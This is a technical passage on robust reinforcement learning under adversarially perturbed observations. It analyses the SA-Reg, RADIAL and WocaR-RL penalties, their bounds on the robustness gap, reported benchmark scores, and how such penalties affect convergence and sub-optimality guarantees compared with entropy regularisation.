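All three penalties depend on the worst output a network could produce for any observation within the perturbation radius $b$. A gradient-based search may miss the worst observation. Interval bounds avoid the search by calculating a range guaranteed to contain every possible output.

The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time. Suppose each input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The weighted sum $\sum_i w_ix_i$ is smallest when inputs with positive weights are at their lower ends and inputs with negative weights are at their upper ends, and largest when these are reversed. Most networks then apply a function such as $\max(0,x)$, which never falls as $x$ rises, so applying it to both ends of the range gives the new range. Zhang and colleagues note that computing efficient versions of such bounds takes a constant factor longer than evaluating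 the network once.

The ranges may be too wide, because the calculation treats the units in a layer as independent. If two units both equal the same input $x$, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, their difference is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Tighter methods, known as convex relaxations, account for some of these dependencies but need more computation. Including the bounds in the training loss also helps, because training then favours weights that give narrow ranges.

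### SA-Reg

SA-Reg, short for state-adversarial regulariser, comes from the same 2020 paper as the state-adversarial MDP. It penalises the largest change in action probabilities that an adversary can cause at a state, measured by total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}_b(s)=\max_{y\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|y)\big).$$

The form of the loss depends on the algorithm. When PPO controls a robot, the policy usually draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu(s)$ comes from a network and whose covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in all states. Zhang and colleagues replace the total variation distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, because $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$ and the KL divergence has a simple formula here. The penalty becomes the squared shift in the mean action, scaled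 by the policy's own randomness and summed over the states in the batch:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{y\in B(s)}\big(\mu(y)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(y)-\mu(s)\big).$$

At $y=s$ the shift and its gradient are both zero, so a plain gradient search that starts from the true state never moves. Zhang and colleagues offer two solutions. One adds random noise to the gradient steps (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD), but it may still miss the worst observation. The other uses a convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on the maximum and minimises that bound instead. This keeps the true penalty below a known value but may not minimise it.

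For DDPG, an algorithm that learns a single action for each state, the penalty is proportional to the largest distance between the action at $s$ and the action at any permitted observation. For a deep Q-network, let $a^*$ be the action with the highest estimated value at $s$. The penalty grows with the largest amount by which any other action's value exceeds that of $a^*$ at a permitted observation. It stops falling once the value of $a^*$ is higher than every alternative's by a small margin at all permitted observations.

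### From action probabilities to return

The performance-difference lemma shows why small changes in action probabilities limit the robustness gap. Let $\nu$ be the worst adversary for $\pi$, and let $\pi_\nu(a|s)=\pi(a|\nu(s))$ be the policy that operates under its attack, so that $J_b(\pi)=J(\pi_\nu)$. The lemma gives

$$J(\pi)-J_b(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\sum_a\big(\pi(a|s)-\pi_\nu(a|s)\big)\,Q^{\pi_\nu}(s,a).$$

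This uses the fact that $V^{\pi_\nu}(s)$ is the average of $Q^{\pi_\nu}(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi_\nu$. In each state, the sum is at most the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities times the difference between the highest and lowest action values. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, every return lies between $-r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so this difference is at most $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

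$$J(\pi)-J_b(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}_b(s)\big].$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the adversary can interfere at every step, and the other because a single wrong action can affect all later rewards. The average is over states the policy visits without an attack, so ordinary runs are enough to estimate it.

The original theorem has a slightly different constant, $2\big(1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big)r_{\max}$, and uses the largest distance over all states instead of the average. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the original proof omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from one of two terms. They derive the corrected bound above from a more general theorem on the difference between two policies. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$,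 the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000.

A correction of 1 per cent hardly matters in practice, but a small example shows that the original constant is false. A machine is either working or broken. While it works, the agent can keep it running, which earns 1, or make a mistake that earns −1 and breaks it for good. Once it is broken, every action earns −1. The policy never makes the mistake when it observes a working machine, and makes it with probability $p$ when it observes a broken one. An adversary reports the working machine as broken. Starting from a working machine, with $\gamma=0.99$, the robustness gap is

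$$\frac{200\,p}{0.01+0.99\,p}.$$

For $p=0.00005$ the gap is 0.995, which exceeds the original theorem's bound of 0.990 but not the corrected bound of 1. As $p$ approaches zero, the ratio of the gap to $p$ approaches 20,000, so no smaller constant would be valid for all problems.

### The size of the bound

With rewards in $[-1,1]$ and $\gamma=0.99$, every return lies between −100 and 100, so the robustness gap cannot exceed 200. The bound is uninformative unless the average distance is below 0.01. In the machine example, the bound is 200 for $p=0.01$, where the true gap is about 100, and 2,000 for $p=0.1$, where the true gap is 183.

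An average distance of 0.01 is a strict requirement. If a normally distributed policy controls a single motor, the worst nearby observation may shift the mean action by only about 0.025 standard deviations. For a deterministic policy, the distance is 0 in states where the adversary cannot change the action and 1 where it can, so the action must be unchangeable in at least 99 per cent of visited states. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of actions that their bounds certified as unchangeable in four Atari games. For the Q-network trained with SA-Reg and convex relaxation, the share was 100 per cent in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent in BankHeist and 47.5 per cent in RoadRunner. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, even the BankHeist figure allows an average distance of up to 0.016, which gives a bound of 320, more than the largest possible gap.

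Most of the constant comes from assuming that a single action can turn the best possible future into the worst. In many tasks the agent can recover from a mistake, so the choice of a single action matters less. If the action values in each state differ by at most 2, the same derivation gives a constant of 200, and the bound is informative for any distance below 1. This version requires knowing the action values under attack, which the simple constant does not.

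During training, the available batch comes from the previous policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Andam and colleagues show that averaging over the batch's states adds a term equal to twice the constant times the average distance between the new and old policies. At $\gamma=0.99$, this term alone reaches 200 when the average distance is 0.005. PPO's clipping does not strictly rule out policy changes of this size.

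Like any bound on the robustness gap, this one gives no information about the sub-optimality gap. A policy that ignores its observations, such as the coin toss in the three-state circle, makes the right-hand side zero despite its low return. In a milder example, Zhang and colleagues' Freeway agent had every action certified by its bounds and scored 30.0 with and without attack, but the ordinary network scored 34.0 without attack. The inequality also does not show how the weight $\lambda$ affects the loss of nominal return.

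### RADIAL

SA-Reg penalises any change in action probabilities, even if the new action is as good as the old one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, which is meant to penalise only harmful changes. RADIAL minimises a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss, which amounts to adding the adversarial loss as a penalty.

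For PPO, the adversarial loss is the ordinary one with the new policy's probabilities replaced by worst-case values. Interval bounds give a lowest probability $\underline\pi(a|s)$ and a highest probability $\overline\pi(a|s)$ for each action, over all permitted observations. RADIAL then uses

$$\hat\pi(a|s)=\begin{cases}\underline\pi(a|s)&\text{if }\hat A\ge0,\\[2pt]\overline\pi(a|s)&\text{if }\hat A<0.\end{cases}$$

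If an action has probability 0.5 at the true state and between 0.3 and 0.7 at nearby observations, the loss uses 0.3 when the action is better than average and 0.7 when it is worse. These values may not add up to 1, and there may be no single observation that produces them all, so the result is an upper bound on the loss under any permitted alteration. Training raises the lowest probability of good actions and lowers the highest probability of bad ones.

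For Q-networks, Oikarinen and colleagues had more success with a penalty on overlapping ranges. Let $a$ be the action taken and $a'$ any other action with a lower value. The penalty for the pair is

$$\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\big)\cdot\max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,a')-\underline Q(s,a)+m\big),$$

where the margin $m$ is half the difference between the two values. Suppose $a$ has value 10 and a range from 8 to 12. An alternative with value 9.8 and a range from 7.8 to 11.8 overlaps almost completely with it but adds only 0.78 to the loss, since confusing the two actions would cost little. An alternative with value 6 and a range from 4 to 8 barely touches it but adds 8. This weighting by the cost of the mistake is missing from SA-Reg.

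The PPO version still considers only one step at a time. It takes states and advantages from undisturbed runs, although an attack would also lead the agent into other states. The bound that Andam and colleagues derive for it has a separate term for each effect:

$$J(\pi)-J_b(\pi)\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\nu}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}_b(s)\big].$$

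The first term is the average one-step loss from acting on the altered observation, in states that the undisturbed policy visits. RADIAL reduces a version of this term. The second term covers the change in which states the agent visits and contains the SA-Reg distance. RADIAL alone leaves this second term uncontrolled, which is a reason to combine the two penalties.

The bound is not necessarily tighter than the one for SA-Reg. The constant in its second term is smaller only if $\gamma\max|A^\pi|<r_{\max}$, which means that no action can change the expected return by much more than the largest single-step reward. If an action can change the expected return by 200, the constant is 3,960,000.

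### WocaR-RL

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, argue that limiting changes in the policy's actions is not enough. They compare two policies that both bring an agent home safely, but one takes a path next to a bomb. A small change in that policy's actions could be disastrous, while the policy that stays away from the bomb can tolerate the same change. Their method, Worst-case-aware Robust RL (WocaR-RL), therefore estimates how much return the policy would keep under attack.

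It does so with a second critic, a network that learns the worst-case action value

$$Q_b(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_b(s')}Q_b(s',a')\Big].$$

The set $A_b(s')$ contains the actions that the trained, deterministic policy would take at some permitted observation of $s'$. The equation has the same form as the one for optimal action values, but takes a minimum over the actions an adversary can provoke instead of a maximum over all actions. Liang and colleagues prove that applying it repeatedly converges, as it does for worst-case state values in the state-adversarial MDP.

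Each training step involves four calculations:

1. Interval bounds or a similar relaxation give a set of actions that contains $A_b(s')$.
2. The algorithm finds the action in this set with the lowest worst-case value, using 50 gradient steps if the actions are continuous.
3. The second critic moves towards the observed reward plus $\gamma$ times this lowest value.
4. The policy update favours actions with a high ordinary advantage and a high value of $Q_b$.

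The first three steps reuse experience from ordinary training, so the method needs no runs under attack. Since the set in step 1 may include actions that no attack could provoke, the exact solution of the modified equation is a lower bound on the worst-case value. A trained critic approximates that solution, so its estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. In tests on two robots, the estimates followed the trend of the actual scores under a strong attack, but on a different scale because training normalised the rewards.

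WocaR-RL also includes the SA-Reg penalty, with a weight for each state:

$$w(s)=\max_aQ^\pi(s,a)-\min_aQ^\pi(s,a).$$

In Pong this weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly matters. The performance-difference lemma supports the choice. Applied in the opposite direction, with advantages computed for the undisturbed policy, it gives

$$J(\pi)-J_b(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_\nu}}\big[w(s)\,\mathrm{TV}_b(s)\big].$$

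Here the average is over states that the agent visits under attack, whereas WocaR-RL averages over states from undisturbed runs.

Andam and colleagues treat the worst-case value term on its own as WocaR-RL and add SA-Reg to it separately. Their bound for this combination is

$$J(\pi)-J_b(\pi)\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_\nu}(s,a)\big]+\frac{4r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}_b(s)\big].$$

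It adds nothing to the SA-Reg bound, although they present it as the reason SA-Reg helps here too. By the performance-difference lemma, the first term equals minus the robustness gap. Moving it to the left-hand side and dividing by 2 gives the earlier inequality. Their proof of a related result for batches from the previous policy reverses these steps by doubling the SA-Reg bound and subtracting the gap from both sides.

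A more convincing explanation comes from another inequality in their paper, which bounds the change in worst-case return from one update to the next. The policy update in WocaR-RL raises the worst-case value of the policy's actions on true observations, but the policy may act differently under attack. Keeping $\mathrm{TV}_b$ small makes its actions under attack similar to those on true observations, so that the improvement carries over. As Liang and colleagues point out, it also shrinks the set $A_b$, which leaves the adversary fewer bad actions to provoke.

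### Scores with and without attack

In the original 2020 experiments, SA-Reg improved the robustness of PPO on all three simulated robots. On Humanoid, the SGLD version raised the lowest score under five attacks from 884 to 6,074 and the score without attack from 5,271 to 6,624. The lowest score rose from 733 to 1,403 on Hopper and from 914 to 2,468 on Walker2d. Because results vary a lot between training runs, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per setting, and most of those with SA-Reg did better under attack than those without.

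Liang and colleagues later compared all three penalties under stronger attacks, including two that use reinforcement learning to find the most damaging alterations. Each table entry gives the score without attack, then the lowest score under any of five attacks.

| Robot | PPO | SA-Reg | RADIAL | WocaR-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
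| Hopper | 3,167 / 160 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 804 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,156 / 2,722 |

WocaR-RL's lowest score is higher than the others' on every robot. It loses some nominal return on Walker2d and Halfcheetah, though much less than the other two penalties do on Halfcheetah.

Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attack. The maximal action difference attack picks the observation that changes the action distribution most. On Walker2d, it reduced RADIAL's score only to 4,494, while the strongest learned attack reduced it to 1,395. SA-Reg scored 3,668 and 1,042 under the same two attacks. The maximal action difference attack maximises almost exactly what SA-Reg minimises, so a good result against it shows mainly that training reduced the penalty. RADIAL's own robot experiments used only this attack.

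Oikarinen and colleagues recognised a similar problem in Atari games and proposed a test that does not depend on a particular attack. At every step, interval bounds give the set of actions an adversary might provoke, and the agent takes the one it values least. In RoadRunner, the SA-Reg agent scored 0 on this test, although it had scored 44,300 under a standard gradient attack. RADIAL scored 45,770 on the same test. The score of 0 may partly reflect loose bounds, since the test can include actions that no real attack would produce.

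A penalty increased nominal return in several cases across the three papers. With DDPG, SA-Reg raised the undisturbed score on Walker2d from 1,870 to 4,540 and on Ant from 1,487 to 2,254. RADIAL scored 5,252 on Walker2d, compared with 3,635 for PPO in the same experiments. The size of these gains depends on how far the baseline fell short of $J^*$. RADIAL's advantage on Walker2d would fall from 1,616 to 632 if it were measured against Zhang and colleagues' PPO agent, which scored 4,620. The size of losses depends on the baseline in the same way. On Halfcheetah, RADIAL's score of 4,724 is 842 below PPO in its own paper but 2,393 below PPO in the comparison by Liang and colleagues.

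The Halfcheetah results also show that a penalty may not be worthwhile if the disturbance is small. In RADIAL's experiments, ordinary PPO scored 5,179 when the attack had half the radius used in training, while RADIAL scored 4,480. PPO's score fell sharply only at the full radius, to 1,484, compared with 4,009 for RADIAL.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested generalisation in ProcGen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. RADIAL scored lower than PPO on the training levels of all three games, for example 7.12 against 8.31 in CoinRun. On unseen levels the difference disappeared in CoinRun and Fruitbot, though not in Jumper. Some of the nominal return lost to the penalty may therefore have come from overfitting to the training levels.

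Training times for the Atari agents were about 35 hours with SA-Reg, 17 with RADIAL and 18 with WocaR-RL.

Liang and colleagues also tested the parts of WocaR-RL separately. Removing the state weights made the Halfcheetah agent less robust, and adding them to plain SA-Reg improved it. On Hopper, WocaR-RL without the SA-Reg term was less robust than the full method but still did well, whereas Andam and colleagues found that the worst-case value term alone gave little protection. Changing the weight on the worst-case value changed the balance between nominal and worst-case return. Liang and colleagues raised this weight gradually during training, from 0 to 0.8 on three of the robots and to 0.5 on Ant.

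## What a penalty does to convergence and sub-optimality bounds

Entropy regularisation, one of the most common kinds, preserves an algorithm's convergence guarantee and its bound on sub-optimality, and can speed up convergence. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that regularisation, which adds a penalty to the objective, removes both guarantees. This is false as a general claim, but closer to the truth for penalties on how a policy reacts to altered observations. With these penalties, weaker forms of both guarantees hold, but they are informative only when the penalty's weight is far below what theory requires for robustness.

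### The loss at the global maximum

Let $\pi_\lambda$ be a policy that maximises $J-\lambda\mathcal{R}$, and let $\pi^*$ maximise $J$ alone. On the penalised objective, $\pi_\lambda$ does at least as well as $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi_\lambda)-\lambda\mathcal{R}(\pi_\lambda)\;\ge\;J^*-\lambda\mathcal{R}(\pi^*).$$

Rearranging gives a bound on the sub-optimality gap:

$$J^*-J(\pi_\lambda)\;\le\;\lambda\big(\mathcal{R}(\pi^*)-\mathcal{R}(\pi_\lambda)\big)\;\le\;\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi^*).$$

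Only the second step requires the penalty to be non-negative. If training stops short of the maximum by some amount, the bound grows by the same amount. By the same argument, no policy with a penalty as low as that of $\pi_\lambda$ has a higher nominal return.

If the penalty is zero at the ordinary optimum, the bound is zero and the penalty does not reduce expected return at any weight. This holds in Li and colleagues' intrinsic model, where the ordinary optimum does not react to the adversary.

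In other cases the bound depends on $\mathcal{R}(\pi^*)$, which the designer does not know before finding $\pi^*$. The total variation penalty, however, is never larger than 1 when averaged over visited states. The gap is then at most $\lambda$, and a designer with tolerance $\varepsilon$ could set $\lambda=\varepsilon$. But this weight is tiny compared with the 20,000 that the corrected SA-Reg bound requires, for $\gamma=0.99$ and $r_{\max}=1$, to make $J-\lambda\mathcal{R}$ a lower bound on the worst-case return. At that weight, the penalty on an average distance above 0.01 exceeds the full range of returns, so any policy that ignores its observations does better on the penalised objective.

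The KL version of the penalty, which most PPO implementations use, grows without limit as the policy becomes more deterministic. If the optimal policy draws its action with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the adversary can shift the mean action by 1, the penalty in that state is 50. Loose interval bounds can raise it further, because training then penalises changes in action that no real observation would cause.

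This analysis fits RADIAL less well because RADIAL's penalty uses advantages estimated for the previous policy. The objective therefore changes with every batch, whereas the inequality applies to the maximum of a single fixed function.

### Stationary points of the penalised objective

The inequality above is only useful if training finds the global maximum. Gradient ascent on $J-\lambda\mathcal{R}$ still converges to a stationary point if both terms are smooth. Suppose the gradients of $J$ and $\mathcal{R}$ change by at most $L_J$ and $L_{\mathcal{R}}$ per unit of distance in the parameters. With a suitable step size, the smallest squared gradient of the penalised objective after $K$ updates is at most

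$$\frac{2\,(L_J+\lambda L_{\mathcal{R}})\,\Delta_0}{K},$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the initial distance from the maximum of that objective. A larger weight therefore slows convergence without preventing it. The exact robustness penalties are not quite smooth, because they have kinks where the worst observation switches from one state to another, and their analysis needs a definition of stationarity that allows for this.

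Convergence to a stationary point is a weak guarantee. The convergence theorem of Jarne Ornia and colleagues assumes that the underlying algorithm reaches an optimum, but that optimum may be local, so the theorem does not always start from a stronger guarantee.

A stronger guarantee requires that the penalised objective has no bad stationary points. This property can fail for a sum even if both terms have it. Consider two functions to be minimised:

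$$f(x)=1-e^{-(x-3)^2},\qquad g(x)=1-e^{-(x+3)^2}.$$

The lost return $f$ and the penalty $g$ each have a single stationary point, their global minimum, at 3 and −3 respectively. Their sum $f+g$ has two equally deep minima, near 3 and −3, and a local maximum at 0. The result is worse with unequal weights. If the penalty has weight 0.5, $f+0.5g$ has a global minimum near 3, with a value of 0.5, and a local minimum near −3, with a value of 1. Gradient descent from any point to the left of about −0.06 ends at the local minimum, where $f$ is nearly 1, although the bound for the global minimum allows at most 0.5. Reducing the weight hardly helps, because the local minimum exists for every weight above about $5\times10^{-14}$.

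Optimisation theory calls a function invex if every stationary point is a global minimum. *Revisiting Invex Functions* (2025) gives an even shorter counterexample. Neither $x-y^2$ nor $-x$ has a stationary point, so both are invex, but their sum $-y^2$ is stationary at $y=0$, where it is largest. An equivalent definition of invexity explains when sums are safe. It requires a function $\eta$, called a kernel, such that for all points $x$ and $u$

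$$f(x)-f(u)\;\ge\;\eta(x,u)^{\top}\nabla f(u).$$

If two functions are invex with the same $\eta$, adding their defining inequalities shows that their sum is invex too. *On invex functions with same η in single and multivalued nonsmooth optimization* (2025) links a shared $\eta$ to the absence of suboptimal stationary points in weighted sums, including sums of nonsmooth functions. There is no general reason to expect a return and a robustness penalty to share an $\eta$. This also affects the lexicographic method that Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose instead of penalties, because their proof asserts that any linear combination of invex objectives is invex.

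### A trap in a two-state MDP

A robustness penalty can create such a trap even in a two-state MDP. In Bhandari and Russo's left–right example, staying left gives a reward of $-1$ per step, each move gives $-2$, and $\gamma=0.9$. Let $\theta_L$ and $\theta_R$ be the probabilities of choosing right in the left and right states, and let half of all runs start in each state. Without a penalty, gradient ascent from the always-left policy reaches the optimal policy, which always chooses right.

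Now suppose an adversary can disguise either state as the other. The total variation penalty is $|\theta_L-\theta_R|$ in both states. Always going right has a penalty of zero, so it remains the global maximum of the penalised objective for every $\lambda$.

At the always-left policy, raising $\theta_R$ increases $J$ at a rate of 0.55, while raising $\theta_L$ reduces it at a rate of 18.05. Raising both together reduces it at a rate of 17.5. Only raising $\theta_R$ alone improves $J$, and this adds to the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$. Always going left is therefore a local maximum of the penalised objective for any $\lambda$ above 0.55. Its nominal return is −10.5, compared with −1 for the optimum.

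The trap appears because the penalty pulls the two probabilities together, which has the same effect as the shared parameter in the original example. If the weight is large enough to keep both equal to some $\theta$, the nominal return is

$$J=27\theta^2-17.5\,\theta-10.5,$$

and training that starts below $\theta=0.324$ moves towards zero. A run that starts from a coin toss still reaches the optimum, so the starting policy matters in a way that it did not before.

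### How small a weight rules out such traps

Gradient domination of $J$ still gives some protection. Take a tabular policy $\pi$ at a stationary point of $J-\lambda\mathcal{R}$. If the policy moves a little way towards any other policy $\bar\pi$, $J$ cannot rise faster than $\lambda$ times the rate at which the penalty rises. The total variation penalty with fixed weights on the states is a convex function of the action probabilities, so this rate is at most $\mathcal{R}(\bar\pi)-\mathcal{R}(\pi)$, which cannot exceed 1. Inserting this into the gradient domination inequality gives

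$$J^*-J(\pi)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda D}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $D$ is again the largest ratio of the optimal policy's state visits to the start distribution. The bound holds at every stationary point and has almost the same form as the one Agarwal and colleagues prove for their penalty on small action probabilities. It also covers a tabular version of SA-Reg with exact gradients, because SA-Reg computes its penalty on the states in the current batch and treats them as fixed during the update.

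In the left–right example, $D=1.9$ and the bound is $19\lambda$. Always going left has a gap of 9.5, so the bound rules it out as a stationary point when $\lambda<0.5$. The true threshold is slightly higher, at 0.55.

For $\gamma=0.99$, $D=10$ and a tolerance of 1, the total variation bound allows a weight of at most 0.001, so the penalty can change the objective by no more than 0.001. At the global maximum, such a weight only affects the choice between policies whose returns are almost equal. This may still be useful, since one of two nearly optimal policies may be much less fragile. But a weight of 0.001 is far below 20,000, and the derivation does not extend to neural networks because gradient domination is not known to hold for them.

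### Weights that select no compromise

Andam and colleagues note that practitioners usually choose the penalty weight by trying several values and keeping it fixed during training. Intermediate weights need not produce intermediate policies, so this method may also fail to give a designer control over the trade-off.

Consider again the single decision with two states and a safe action. A policy that picks the matching action with probability $p$ and the safe action otherwise has a nominal return of $0.6+0.4p$. Its action probabilities at the two observations differ by a total variation distance of $p$. Training therefore maximises

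$$0.6+(0.4-\lambda)\,p.$$

For $\lambda$ below 0.4 the solution is $p=1$, and for $\lambda$ above 0.4 it is $p=0$. At 0.4 every $p$ is equally good. Allowing other policies does not change this result, because reducing the distance with the wrong action loses more return than reducing it with the safe one.

A designer with a tolerance of 0.2 would want $p=0.5$, which has a nominal return of 0.8 and a worst-case return of 0.3, but no fixed weight selects it. The objective is also almost flat near the threshold, with a slope of only 0.01 at $\lambda=0.39$, so the final value of $p$ may depend more on the length of the run than on the weight.

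This problem has no suboptimal local maxima, since the return is linear in the action probabilities and the penalty is convex. The jump occurs because the frontier between return and penalty is a straight line, and a weighted sum always has a maximum at one end of a straight line. Where the frontier bends inwards, which can happen in problems with many steps, no weight makes the policies on that stretch optimal, even tied with others.

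The result depends on the form of the penalty, as the table shows for the same problem. The last column gives the highest worst-case return that any policy with the same nominal return could achieve.

| Penalty | Weight | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total variation | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Squared total variation | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
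| KL divergence | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| KL divergence | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Squaring the distance removes the jump. The solution is then $p=0.2/\lambda$ for weights above 0.2, so each compromise corresponds to a different weight. Choosing the weight for a particular compromise in advance still requires knowing the frontier.

The KL divergence gives a worse result in this example. It is infinite if the policy gives an action zero probability at one observation and a positive probability at the other. To avoid this, the penalised policy sometimes takes the wrong action. At a weight of 0.29, it picks the matching action with probability 0.69 and the wrong one with probability 0.31, and it never picks the safe one. A mixture of the matching and safe actions would have the same nominal return and a worst-case return of 0.46 instead of 0.31. The jump also remains, at a weight of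 about 0.296. For the normal distributions used in robot control, the KL penalty is a squared shift in the mean action, so it should behave more like the squared distance.

### Why entropy regularisation keeps its guarantees

Entropy regularisation rewards a policy for keeping its actions random, usually so that it continues to explore. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, study the objective

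$$J_\tau(\pi)=J(\pi)+\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\frac{1}{\pi(a|s)}\Big].$$

The inner sum is the entropy of the action probabilities. It lies between 0, for a deterministic policy, and $\log|A|$, for a policy that gives every action the same probability. Since this range is known in advance, the argument for the global maximum gives a bound without any unknown quantity:

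$$J^*-J(\pi_\tau)\;\le\;\frac{\tau\log|A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

With four actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\tau=0.01$, the loss is at most 1.39, out of a possible 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The bound can be loose. In the single decision with a safe action, $\tau=0.5$ gives probabilities of 0.63 for the matching action, 0.28 for the safe one and 0.09 for the wrong one. The nominal return is 0.80, a loss of 0.20 compared with the bound of 0.55. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) examines this approximation error in general.

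The global maximum is also within reach. Cen and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient with exact values converges to it at a geometric rate. With step size $\eta$, each update shrinks the bound on the error by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$, or by a factor of $\gamma$ for the largest step they allow. This convergence is to the best policy for $J_\tau$, as they emphasise, but a small enough $\tau$ makes that policy nearly optimal for $J$. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ they choose

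$$\tau=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}{4\log|A|}$$

and reduce the error on $J_\tau$ to $\varepsilon/2$. With four actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, their bound requires about 640 updates, compared with the 20,000 that Agarwal and colleagues' bound requires without regularisation. Errors in the estimated values do not destroy the result. The algorithm converges at the same rate until it reaches an error floor proportional to the estimation error.

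The speed of convergence depends on the algorithm. For ordinary gradient ascent with an entropy term, Cen and colleagues cite a geometric rate from Mei and colleagues that depends on the smallest action probability reached during training. This probability stays above zero, but the theory they review does not rule out an exponentially small value.

The guarantees do not come from ordinary concavity, since even the one-state problem is not concave in the softmax parameters. They come from the form of the Bellman update, which Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, write for a general class of penalties. For entropy it becomes

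$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_{\pi(\cdot|s)}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\big[Q(s,a)-\tau\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

The maximum involves only the action probabilities in state $s$. Entropy is strictly concave in them, so each state has exactly one solution, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$. Improving the policy in one state does not make any other state worse, so dynamic programming works as it does in an ordinary MDP. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) describes the general case, in which the penalty is any strongly convex function of each state's action probabilities. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) reports that a framework Geist and colleagues developed for such problems leads to the same error bounds as for standard MDPs.

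Robustness penalties do not have this form. The SA-Reg penalty at $s$ compares $\pi(\cdot|s)$ with $\pi(\cdot|y)$ at the worst permitted observation $y$. Changing the policy in one state can therefore change the penalty in every state that the adversary can disguise as it, and can also change which observation is worst. In the left–right example, making the always-left policy more likely to stay right improves the return only from the right state but raises the penalty in both states.

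This dependence between states would be harmless if the penalty were convex in the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency of each state–action pair. The nominal return is linear in these frequencies, so subtracting a convex penalty leaves a concave objective with no bad local maxima. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses this hidden convexity to prove global convergence of the last policy, not just of the best policy found during training, under assumptions that include a smooth and locally invertible map between parameters and frequencies. The total variation penalty is not convex in the occupancy measure, since the always-left policy is a bad local maximum.

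Entropy regularisation can't simply replace a robustness penalty, because it makes actions more random whether or not an adversary can confuse the states. In the example with $\tau=0.5$, the worst-case return rises from 0 to 0.26, but other policies with the same nominal return reach 0.30. With a very large $\tau$, all three actions become equally likely and the nominal and worst-case returns both approach 0.53, below the 0.6 that the safe action earns with or without an attack.

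### Recent convergence results

Recent work has extended global convergence results beyond finite tables, but mainly for entropy regularisation. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, allow continuous states and actions. Their policies are softmax functions of a linear combination of features, and they assume that the same features can represent the regularised action values, up to a term that depends only on the state. They prove a form of gradient domination in which the constant may vary with the policy, and show that this constant stays above a positive bound during training. The sub-optimality of the regularised objective therefore shrinks exponentially under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps.

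*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) proves gradient domination directly for a linear system with quadratic costs. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves convergence at a geometric rate, up to an error from what the features cannot represent. None of these theorems covers a penalty on the worst nearby observation.

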